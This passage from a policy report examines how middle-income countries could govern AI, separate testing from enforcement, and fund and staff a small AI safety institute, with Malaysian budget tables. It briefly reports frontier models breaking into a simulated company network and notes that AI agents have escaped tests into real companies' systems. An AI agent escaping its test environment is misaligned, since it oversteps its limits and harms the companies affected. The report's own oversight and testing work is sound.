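Galdon Clavell and Magaard also make two factual errors. They count eleven members of the International Network, which has ten. They describe the International AI Safety Report as the network's first report, and treat its focus on frontier models as evidence of the institutes' priorities. Independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio write the report, which came out of the 2023 Bletchley summit. An interim version appeared in May 2024, six months before the network first met. The British institute hosts the report's secretariat, which may explain the confusion.

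### Governing deployment or constraining developers

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, also wants these countries to concentrate on AI in use, but for political reasons. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he argues that countries other than the United States and China can do little to influence how developers build frontier models and should stop trying.

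Leicht's main example is the EU's AI Act. Its enforcement has been delayed repeatedly, and a developer that finds a rule too burdensome can ask the US government to fight it. Europe's data protection law spread more easily because officials negotiated it while few voters or presidents were paying attention, but AI now attracts that attention. Leicht adds that pursuing such rules also does harm at home, because a country uses up its bargaining power with Washington on rules that mostly benefit everyone else. Safety advocates then lose influence over problems their governments could solve.

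Leicht wants these countries to prepare for misuse, since criminals may first target rich populations whose governments have weak defences. Leicht also wants them to develop defensive technology and protect their economies from losing income to American AI companies. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) makes the economic case that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and industries. For an institute, this would mean testing the chatbot that a bank or hospital uses and helping its owner defend it.

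Most governments already focus their AI prohibitions on uses rather than capabilities. Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found, 90 ban or restrict a use and 24 concern what a system can do.

The best reply to Leicht is that some risks arise in training and reach every country. Schwab and colleagues point out that whether an image model can produce sexual pictures of children depends on its training data and safety tuning. If it can, every product built on it inherits that ability. A Malaysian company can filter its own app, but users can switch to another app that runs on the same model. A fault in the model may also look like many unrelated incidents to regulators who each see one product.

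This reply is right about where the danger comes from, but it doesn't show that Kenya or Malaysia can remove it. Leicht is probably right that neither could do so alone. The EU has a better chance, and its rules may protect people elsewhere. If the rules lead a developer to change the model itself, selling the safer version everywhere will often be cheaper than maintaining two versions. If they require only documents and disclosures, the developer can provide those only to European customers, leaving everyone else with the same model and less information about it.

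A small institute could draw on the EU's powers at little cost by recording serious incidents under the same harm categories as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and sending the records to the AI Office, which can demand an explanation from the developer. Schwab and colleagues suggest this but warn that the better-funded partner tends to set the agenda. The office is also short of resources for its own work, so it might not follow up a report from Nairobi quickly.

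Others want these countries to be more ambitious. A plan published by the research group Forethought would have middle powers keep as much economic and military leverage as they can and use it to ensure that superintelligent AI refuses to help the United States or China disempower them. Leicht proposed in an interview published by Reed that allied democracies build their own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years. Few middle-income countries have the leverage for Forethought's plan or could contribute much to Leicht's.

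Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, give another reason for countries to set their own priorities. Rich countries and large companies have shaped most international AI rules, and rules copied from the EU may not suit a country with different needs and less capacity to enforce them. A middle-income country's institute would do best to spend most of its time on systems used locally, over which its government has authority, and less on finding faults in widely used models to report to others.

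### Separating testing from enforcement

There are three good reasons to have another body, rather than the institute, punish a company whose system fails a test.

Developers choose who may test their unreleased models, and they may prefer a tester that can't fine them. The British institute got early access to Anthropic's Mythos, while the EU, which has much stronger powers, was offered access only after talks, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). This is weak evidence, because Britain also had skilled testers and years of contact with the company. Most other governments got no access, though few of their institutes had powers that might deter a developer. A lack of powers is therefore not enough to get access, though it may help an institute that developers already respect.

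People are also more candid with someone who can't punish them. India has designed its planned AI incident database so that reporting carries no threat of a penalty, and a central bank committee recommended a tolerant approach for the same reason. The African and Asian projects that Galdon Clavell and Magaard assessed voluntarily gave their assessors documents, code, training data and models. This candour helped the assessors find faults, but it didn't ensure that anyone would fix them. A team that fixed every fault received neither a certificate nor an advantage in winning contracts.

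Finally, an institute that tests AI systems can work faster than a regulator that enforces rules. The institute can warn a company the same day it finds a fault, while a regulator that wants to fine the company must usually give notice, hear its side and gather evidence that will survive an appeal.

The approach used in air accident investigation would suit an AI institute well, because it keeps these advantages without letting companies ignore the findings. The US National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena records after a plane crash, but it can't ground or fine an airline and leaves punishment to others. It sends its recommendations to the transport department, which by law must reply within 90 days and give reasons if it refuses to follow them.

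Suppose an AI safety institute finds that a bank's chatbot reveals other customers' balances in one in 50 attempts. It gives the bank ten days to fix the fault, then repeats the test. If the chatbot fails again, the institute sends the central bank the version number, the method and the transcripts. The central bank can order the chatbot offline, and it must publish within 30 days what it did or why it did nothing. This gives the bank a reason to fix the fault without any threat from the institute.

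This arrangement can start with existing regulators. Financial supervisors have regular contact with banks and can act without waiting for an AI law. A government can also set conditions on what it buys. In Japan, a 2026 guideline requires suppliers of generative AI to ministries to pass checks before release and after a major update. But financial supervisors can't act against a hospital, and purchasing rules don't bind a company that sells only to the public.

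A general AI authority could cover those gaps. According to Baker McKenzie, Malaysia's proposed Central AI Authority would hand powers to a sector regulator only if that regulator had enough legal authority, expertise and capacity. But the authority would also enforce the law, so a start-up that joined its supervised trials would reveal its weaknesses to a body that might later penalise it. Malaysia could reduce this problem by having the institute run the trials, as long as the institute was independent of the company that promotes AI.

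The institute would need a clear rule on what it passes to the regulator. Companies would stop volunteering information if it passed on everything, but if it passed on nothing, a company could protect itself from enforcement by confessing to the institute first. A compromise works in American aviation, where pilots report near misses to NASA, which removes their names before the regulator sees the reports. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. An AI institute could likewise keep voluntary reports confidential unless someone had suffered serious harm or the company had left a dangerous fault in place.

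Regulators will sometimes want more tests than a small institute can run. In May 2026, Singapore announced a programme to accredit private firms that test AI systems (EDB Singapore, *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems*, 2026). A regulator elsewhere could require a bank to hire an accredited firm, and the institute could check a sample of the results. The regulator should choose the firm, because a firm that depends on the bank for its next contract has a reason to be lenient.

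## What an institute costs and how a middle-income country could pay for and staff one

A small AI safety institute with 25 people would cost roughly US$4 million a year, about half of it for staff. Britain's institute spends about US$88 million a year, far more than most middle-income governments could justify. A small institute may find it harder to retain staff than to fund their salaries.

### Budgets and staff compared

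Governments publish these budgets in forms that are hard to compare, so the table shows them in US dollars a year, along with what each sum covers. A dash means a figure is missing or can't be converted to a yearly amount.

| Body | Published money | US$ a year | Staff | What the money is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £66 million a year | 88 million | About 100 to more than 250, depending on the source | Yearly budget; excludes most computing |
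| United States | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan over two years | 10–15 million | About 30 | Yearly budget plus temporary loan |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million | – | – | One-off set-up money; also covers regulation |
| Canada | C$50 million for 2024–29 | 7.3 million | – | Multi-year total |
| Singapore | S$50 million over five years | 7.4 million | – | Multi-year total; covers the whole Digital Trust Centre |
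| Malaysia | Just under RM15 million for 2027 | 3.6 million | – | Covers all of AI Malaysia |
| India | ₹20.46 crore over five years | 0.5 million | – | Multi-year total; covers the whole Safe and Trusted AI pillar |
| South Korea | – | – | About 30 planned | – |
| Germany | – | – | Drawn from two agencies | Proposals range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year |

The Canadian and EU figures come from the Centre for Future Generations. Its 2024 comparison described Japan's funding as unclear and found that Australia had not yet announced detailed plans. Kenya's proposed institute has no published budget.

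*Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), a position paper by Germany's digital industry association Bitkom, gives the highest headcount for the British institute, at 250 staff. With that many staff, the institute would spend about US$350,000 per person, excluding most of its computing costs.

Published comparisons can mislead a finance ministry. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a 2026 report by Dias for the non-profit Partnership on AI, lists US$36.5 million as Canada's allocation for 2025. That is roughly the value of Canada's C$50 million, which covers five years, so the report seems to treat five years' money as one year's. It also lists US$82 million for the American institute, which is about eight times the institute's grant and close to what Britain's £66 million was worth at the start of 2025.

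### Germany opens an institute before deciding its budget

Germany's National Security Council decided on June 8, 2026 to create AISI Deutschland, more than two years after the country signed the Seoul statement. The institute started work in Berlin on August 31. For now it consists of staff at two existing agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) covers attacks and misuse, and the Federal Network Agency covers unintended faults, such as a medical AI that misses a tumour, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*.

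The Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026) reported that in late October the German government still had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding. In November the Greens asked parliament to call for a strong, independent testing body, and parliament sent their motion to committee, according to the Bundestag's *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026).

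The federal budget shows little about what the institute costs. The 2027 draft raises one BSI spending line by €58.4 million to €153.7 million, according to Bitkom's *Der Bundeshaushalt 2027 aus Sicht der digitalen Wirtschaft* (2026), but that line pays for the agency's specialist work in general. The Netzpolitik news article *Bund verschleiert KI-Ausgaben* found that only three of the digital ministry's more than 80 budget lines were clearly for AI. A country that wants to know whether its institute is good value should give it a separate budget line from the start.

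Bitkom wants at least €100 million for the first two years and at least €75 million a year after that, but would release the money in stages as the institute hired leading specialists. Staging is a good idea for poorer countries too, because an institute that receives its money before it has hired experts will be tempted to spend it on buildings and consultants.

### A yearly budget for 25 people in Malaysia

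Malaysia is a useful example because it has an institute to staff and a published allocation to compare with the cost estimate. The costs of salaries, premises and grants below are assumptions, which the ministry would need to replace with real offers and quotes. The computing prices and the mark-up for overheads come from published sources.

| Posts | Number | Yearly pay each (US$) | Total (US$) |
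|---|---|---|---|
| Director | 1 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Technical leads | 4 | 75,000 | 300,000 |
| Engineers and researchers | 12 | 45,000 | 540,000 |
| Language and field specialists | 4 | 30,000 | 120,000 |
| Law, policy and operations | 4 | 30,000 | 120,000 |
| **Total** | **25** | | **1,200,000** |

Employing someone costs more than their salary. A Bundestag document gives the cost of two extra posts at the Federal Network Agency as €211,000 for pay, €69,000 for direct expenses and €82,000 for shared overheads. The total of €362,000 is about 1.7 times the pay. That ratio may be too low for Malaysia, where salaries are smaller but a laptop or a flight to a network meeting costs much the same.

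Dias reports that renting processors from Google Cloud costs between about US$500 and US$64,000 a month, depending on their power. Dias also reports that HELM, a large Stanford University benchmark that measured 30 models in 42 scenarios, cost US$38,001 in fees for the closed models and used about 19,500 processor-hours for the open ones. That is about 100 days of work for a machine with eight processors. The example allows for six months of the most powerful rented option and ten rounds of closed-model testing at HELM's price.

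| Item | Basis | Cost (US$) | If pay doubles (US$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 25 people | 1,200,000 | 2,400,000 |
| Overheads | 70% of the original pay | 840,000 | 840,000 |
| Rented processors | 6 months at $64,000 | 384,000 | 384,000 |
| Access to closed models | 10 rounds at $38,000 | 380,000 | 380,000 |
| Storage and software | Assumed | 136,000 | 136,000 |
| Secure premises | Assumed | 400,000 | 400,000 |
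| University grants | 8 at $75,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| **Total** | | **3,940,000** | **5,140,000** |

The institute would need slightly more than the government has given all of AI Malaysia for 2027. Doubling everyone's pay would raise the total by only 30%, because laptops, processors and locks would still cost the same. If overheads doubled too, the total would reach about US$6 million.

Planning for doubled pay is reasonable. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry report that found pay for AI safety specialists had risen by 45% since 2023. One engineer on the top London salary of £145,000 would cost as much as four of the engineers in the example.

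The yearly budget leaves out one-off costs, such as fitting out a secure room, and these can be large. The Bundestag document adds €4 million in one-off spending over four years to the cost of the two German posts. That averages €1 million a year, nearly three times the yearly cost of the posts.

Privacy law can also raise an institute's costs. Dias says that AICE Africa, a research organisation in Kenya, keeps data on local devices and uses blockchain cryptography to assess AI systems without breaking data protection laws in the region. Both techniques are difficult and expensive. Dias says that removing names and other identifying details could protect privacy equally well at a fraction of the cost. A government could therefore save its institute money by changing the rules on test data, although people can sometimes still be identified after those details are removed.

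### Tests are cheap to run and expensive to build

On December 1, 2026, the British institute published results from its hardest hacking test so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. It built the network in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre and did not deliberately plant a way in, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that the median run took about 15 hours and cost US$168. At that price, all 12 runs would cost about US$2,000.

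Building the network took five months. If five engineers on the Malaysian salaries worked on it full-time for that period, they would cost about US$160,000 with overheads, the same as about 950 runs. British staff cost far more, and the size of the British team isn't public.

Hard tests are expensive to build, and an institute has to keep paying engineers to repair and replace them. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, and a test that every new model passes can't show which is more dangerous. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error also started the models further inside the network than the testers intended.

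The US$168 also excludes access to versions of these models with their protections against hacking requests switched off. Only the developer could supply those versions, so an institute may not be able to buy them. A small institute would do better to borrow hacking tests from a partner and spend its own time building tests that nobody else will write.

Many of those concern language and local prejudice, and they also take a lot of work. In Dias's Indian example, researchers adapted a well-known test of bias that had no questions about caste. They checked the question templates by hand, had people confirm that they made sense in India, and used machine translation, corrected by human translators, to put them into seven languages. They also had to design new measures before they could test any models. For another project, the Indian group Tattle brought together social workers, journalists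 and other native Hindi speakers, who wrote or adapted more than 1,000 prompts on hate speech and sex crimes.

Once such a test exists, a neighbouring country that shares the language can run it and pay only for computing, so it makes sense to publish the prompts. But developers can train their models on public questions, so the institute could keep a fifth of the prompts private and compare scores on the two sets.

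### Where the money could come from

The national budget should pay for permanent staff, since few good engineers will leave a secure job for a post that depends on a donor's next decision. Canada's five-year allocation, for example, lets managers offer contracts longer than a year. But parliament can cut budget money, or the ministry can fail to spend it, as happened with India's AI mission.

Annual budgets are also poorly suited to this work, because a new model can change an institute's priorities within weeks. SPRIND, a German state-owned company that funds high-risk inventions, offers a partial solution. The law lets SPRIND carry 30% of its yearly allocation into later years and move it between approved purposes, as Pralle and colleagues explain.

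A government with no new money for an institute can move some from other parts of its budget. The Tony Blair Institute's *Delivering AI Impact* (2026) recommends this to low- and middle-income countries, and the EU did this when it set up the AI Office. But a ministry that loses money to the institute will try to take it back.

Regulated companies could pay a levy, as they do to fund Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority. If 50 large banks, insurers, hospital groups and phone companies each paid US$20,000 a year, they would cover about a quarter of the Malaysian budget. The levy would need a law, and the companies would expect some influence in return. Companies should owe the levy even in years when the institute doesn't test them, so that its income doesn't depend on repeat customers.

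Development banks usually lend for projects, so their loans suit equipment and training better than salaries. Jamaica's BIGEE innovation programme started with US$25 million from the Inter-American Development Bank, according to Ramlal's *Caribbean AI Taskforce Final Report on AI Harmonization*. If a government borrowed that much to put AI into public services and set aside 2% for testing, the institute would get US$500,000. The lender would have good reason to agree because it wants the services to work. But the country would have to repay the loan, and Ramlal points out that Caribbean states often count as too rich for the cheapest loans.

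Foreign aid doesn't have to be repaid, but it is temporary. Germany's FAIR Forward programme worked with Eticas and local experts on a method for assessing AI systems, and piloted it in six countries or settings in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Such a project can train an institute's first testers, but before it starts, the government should agree who will pay them after it ends.

Philanthropy has similar limits. The AI Safety Fund, which four AI developers and several philanthropists started in 2023 with more than US$10 million, has paid for safety research. Foundations can decide faster than a ministry and may take risks that a ministry won't, but they can also lose interest just as quickly. This fund's backers also include companies whose models an institute would test. A foundation grant would suit a one-off job such as building a Swahili or Malay test set.

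Free credits from developers create the most direct conflict of interest, because an institute that relied on one company's credits would risk losing them each time it published a bad result about that company's models. An institute can usually afford to refuse credits, since at HELM's price a large round of closed-model testing costs less than one engineer's salary in the Malaysian example. If it does accept them, it should publish their value and keep enough money in reserve to finish the test without them.

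A country could reduce its costs most by sharing an institute with its neighbours. Ten countries could run the Malaysian example for US$394,000 each. Ramlal recommends shared oversight bodies for the Caribbean because no single state there can afford the specialists. He would rather strengthen an existing regional organisation than create one, which should save time and the cost of a second administration. But the Caribbean Community still has no joint AI policy, and a pooled institute would struggle if its largest contributor stopped paying. The UN's proposed global fund might eventually help, but it has no donors yet.

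For Malaysia, a sensible mix would be US$2.44 million from the budget, for staff, overheads and secure premises, and US$1 million from a levy, for computing and some of the university grants. Donors could supply the remaining US$500,000. If they withdrew, the institute would have to cut most of its grants to universities but would keep all its own staff.

### Hiring and keeping people

Bitkom's paper argues that a German institute must first hire a technical leader with an international reputation, because good researchers want to work with other good researchers. Early hiring in London and Brussels fits this argument. Within 81 days of its start, the British institute's predecessor had recruited people with a combined 50 years of experience at leading AI companies, according to the Centre for Future Generations. The EU AI Office still had no chief scientist or head of its AI safety unit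 after 104 days. But Britain also had more money and a prime minister who helped recruit the first specialists.

Most middle-income countries cannot attract someone of that standing for a whole career. They could offer a three-year term, or appoint a respected scientist living abroad as a part-time adviser and a capable local manager as director.

**Pay outside civil service scales.** German rules generally stop bodies that depend on federal money from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. SPRIND can make its own exceptions when it has compelling reasons, and Bitkom wants similar freedom for the AI institute. Pralle and colleagues favour a state-owned company for the same purpose, but warn that the legal form does not bring this freedom unless parliament grants it. Malaysia already has a state-owned company, AI Malaysia, and should check whether its rules let it pay what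 a security engineer could earn at a bank. Higher pay for a few will annoy their colleagues, but it would be easier to defend if the institute published a ceiling and limited the exception to named technical posts.

A **joint post** lets a university lecturer work at the institute for, say, two days a week at 40% of a full-time salary. The institute gets an expert it couldn't hire full-time, and the lecturer keeps a permanent job and can recommend good students. The arrangement works badly for urgent tests, which can't wait until the end of term. The contract needs to state who may publish the results.

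Staff on **secondment** from a central bank, a cybersecurity agency or a phone company can fill posts within weeks, but their employer takes them back after a year or two, often just as they have become useful. Borrowing staff from a regulator can also discourage developers from sharing confidential information, a problem that Pralle and colleagues see in Germany's arrangement. They suggest that the institute might share only general findings with the two agencies in that arrangement. A smaller institute could instead deny staff borrowed from a regulator access to developers' confidential information.

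An institute could recruit citizens working abroad through a **return fellowship** of two or three years. Malaysia's Returning Expert Programme, a related scheme, gave professionals a flat 15% income tax rate for five years. A tax break is worth little without a suitable job to return to, which the institute could provide. Some fellows will leave again when their term ends, so each should train a local deputy.

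Contractors suit short jobs with a clear end, such as installing a sealed test network or checking translations. According to Dias, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation in 2025 matched 17 companies that use AI with 16 testing specialists from nine places, so a country can also hire firms from abroad. A contractor takes its knowledge away when the job ends and may also sell advice to the companies being tested, so the institute should own the code and write the final judgement itself.

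#### The first ten posts, in order

1. **Director.** The director should know enough about AI to judge the testers' work and be able to get a meeting with a minister.
2. **Head of operations.** Someone has to hire people quickly and buy computing without a six-month tender.
3. **Lead evaluation engineer.** This person chooses the first tests and sets the standard for everyone hired later.
4. **Security engineer.** An agent that can hack needs a sealed environment before anyone switches it on.
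5. **Evaluation engineer.** With two engineers, one can repeat the other's work and find mistakes.
6. **Language specialist.** The first tests should be in languages that foreign institutes don't cover.
7. **Lawyer.** Testing a bank's live chatbot without permission may be a crime, and agreements with developers need careful reading.
8. **Statistician.** Small test samples make it easy to mistake chance for a real difference.
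9. **Red-teamer.** This person tries to break the safeguards of products already in use.
10. **Regulatory liaison.** Findings need to reach an official who can act on them.

An institute that borrowed a lawyer from its ministry could hire the statistician earlier. Hiring the security engineer later would be a mistake, since even well-funded developers have let AI agents escape from tests into real companies' systems.

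### What is known about specialists leaving

"Brain drain" comes up often in discussions of AI in poorer countries, usually without numbers. Dias interviewed 20 practitioners in Africa, Asia and Latin America and describes skilled people moving to richer countries for better pay and careers, but gives no emigration rate. Ramlal warns that Caribbean workers who lose their jobs to AI often leave the region or stop working. These are mainly call-centre and office workers, so the warning is weak evidence about AI specialists.

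Emigration figures would omit an engineer who stays in Kuala Lumpur or Nairobi but works remotely for a foreign company. The institute would still lose that engineer, although the country would keep the income tax and perhaps some part-time teaching. An institute could collect better evidence by recording which candidates turn down its offers, why staff resign and where they go next.

Until it has such records, the institute should plan to lose people. If a quarter of the 17 technical staff in the Malaysian example left each year, it would have to replace about four. Two people should therefore know how to run each important test, and the instructions should be good enough for a third to follow. A yearly retention bonus of a fifth of salary for the 12 engineers would cost US$108,000, or less than 3% of the budget. The bonus could keep a local bank from hiring the whole team, though it might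 not keep someone with an offer from San Francisco.

People also stay for reasons other than money. Bitkom, an industry association, expects the mission and the quality of the work to attract top specialists more than pay. It has some interest in saying so, since its members compete for the same people, but the British institute has hired staff who gave up far larger pay packages. A small institute can let staff work on real systems that affect millions of people and publish under their own names, but it loses that advantage if its engineers spend their days writing briefing notes.

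### What to do with US$500,000, US$4 million or US$12 million

**With US$500,000 a year,** a government should hire five people and place them in a university or a central bank, which already has offices, payroll and lawyers. At the Malaysian salaries, five engineers would cost about US$380,000 with overheads. Access to commercial models would cost another US$40,000, leaving about US$80,000 to pay native speakers to check the models' answers.

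Dias recommends that a country start by mapping the risks that matter most locally, with help from affected communities as well as technical experts. A team of five could do this in a few months of workshops. The team could then translate Singapore's published tests of office agents and run them on the three or four products the government uses most.

Checking organisations is cheaper than checking models, and Dias suggests it where technical testing is too difficult. The team could ask whether a hospital has named someone responsible for its diagnostic software, tested it on local patients and kept a record of errors. An international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, provides much of the checklist. A hospital can meet these requirements and still have bad software, so the team should also test a few systems directly. It should leave tests involving weapons or serious hacking to others.

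With US$4 million, a country can afford the 25-person institute. It could test open models on rented processors, examine several systems in depth each year and keep a sealed environment for testing agents. If the members of the International Network let it join, it could also take a full part in their exercises, running the models as well as translating prompts. The university grants should fund test sets that the institute itself will use. If good candidates keep refusing its offers, it should raise pay and hire 20 people instead of 25.

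With about US$12 million a year, the institute could employ 60 people at twice the average pay in the Malaysian example. Staff would cost US$7.8 million including overheads, leaving US$2 million for computing, US$1 million for secure premises and US$1.2 million for grants. This budget would be enough to build some difficult tests, replace them as models improve, and keep a team free for the weeks around a major release. The institute could then make a serious request for access to models before deployment.

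The institute should still rent most of its computing. The most powerful option in Dias's price range costs US$768,000 for a full year, while its own data centre would need cooling, reliable power and engineers. The main exception is personal or secret data that must legally stay in the country. For that, a small local machine would usually be enough, or a share of a public data centre such as the one Malaysia plans.
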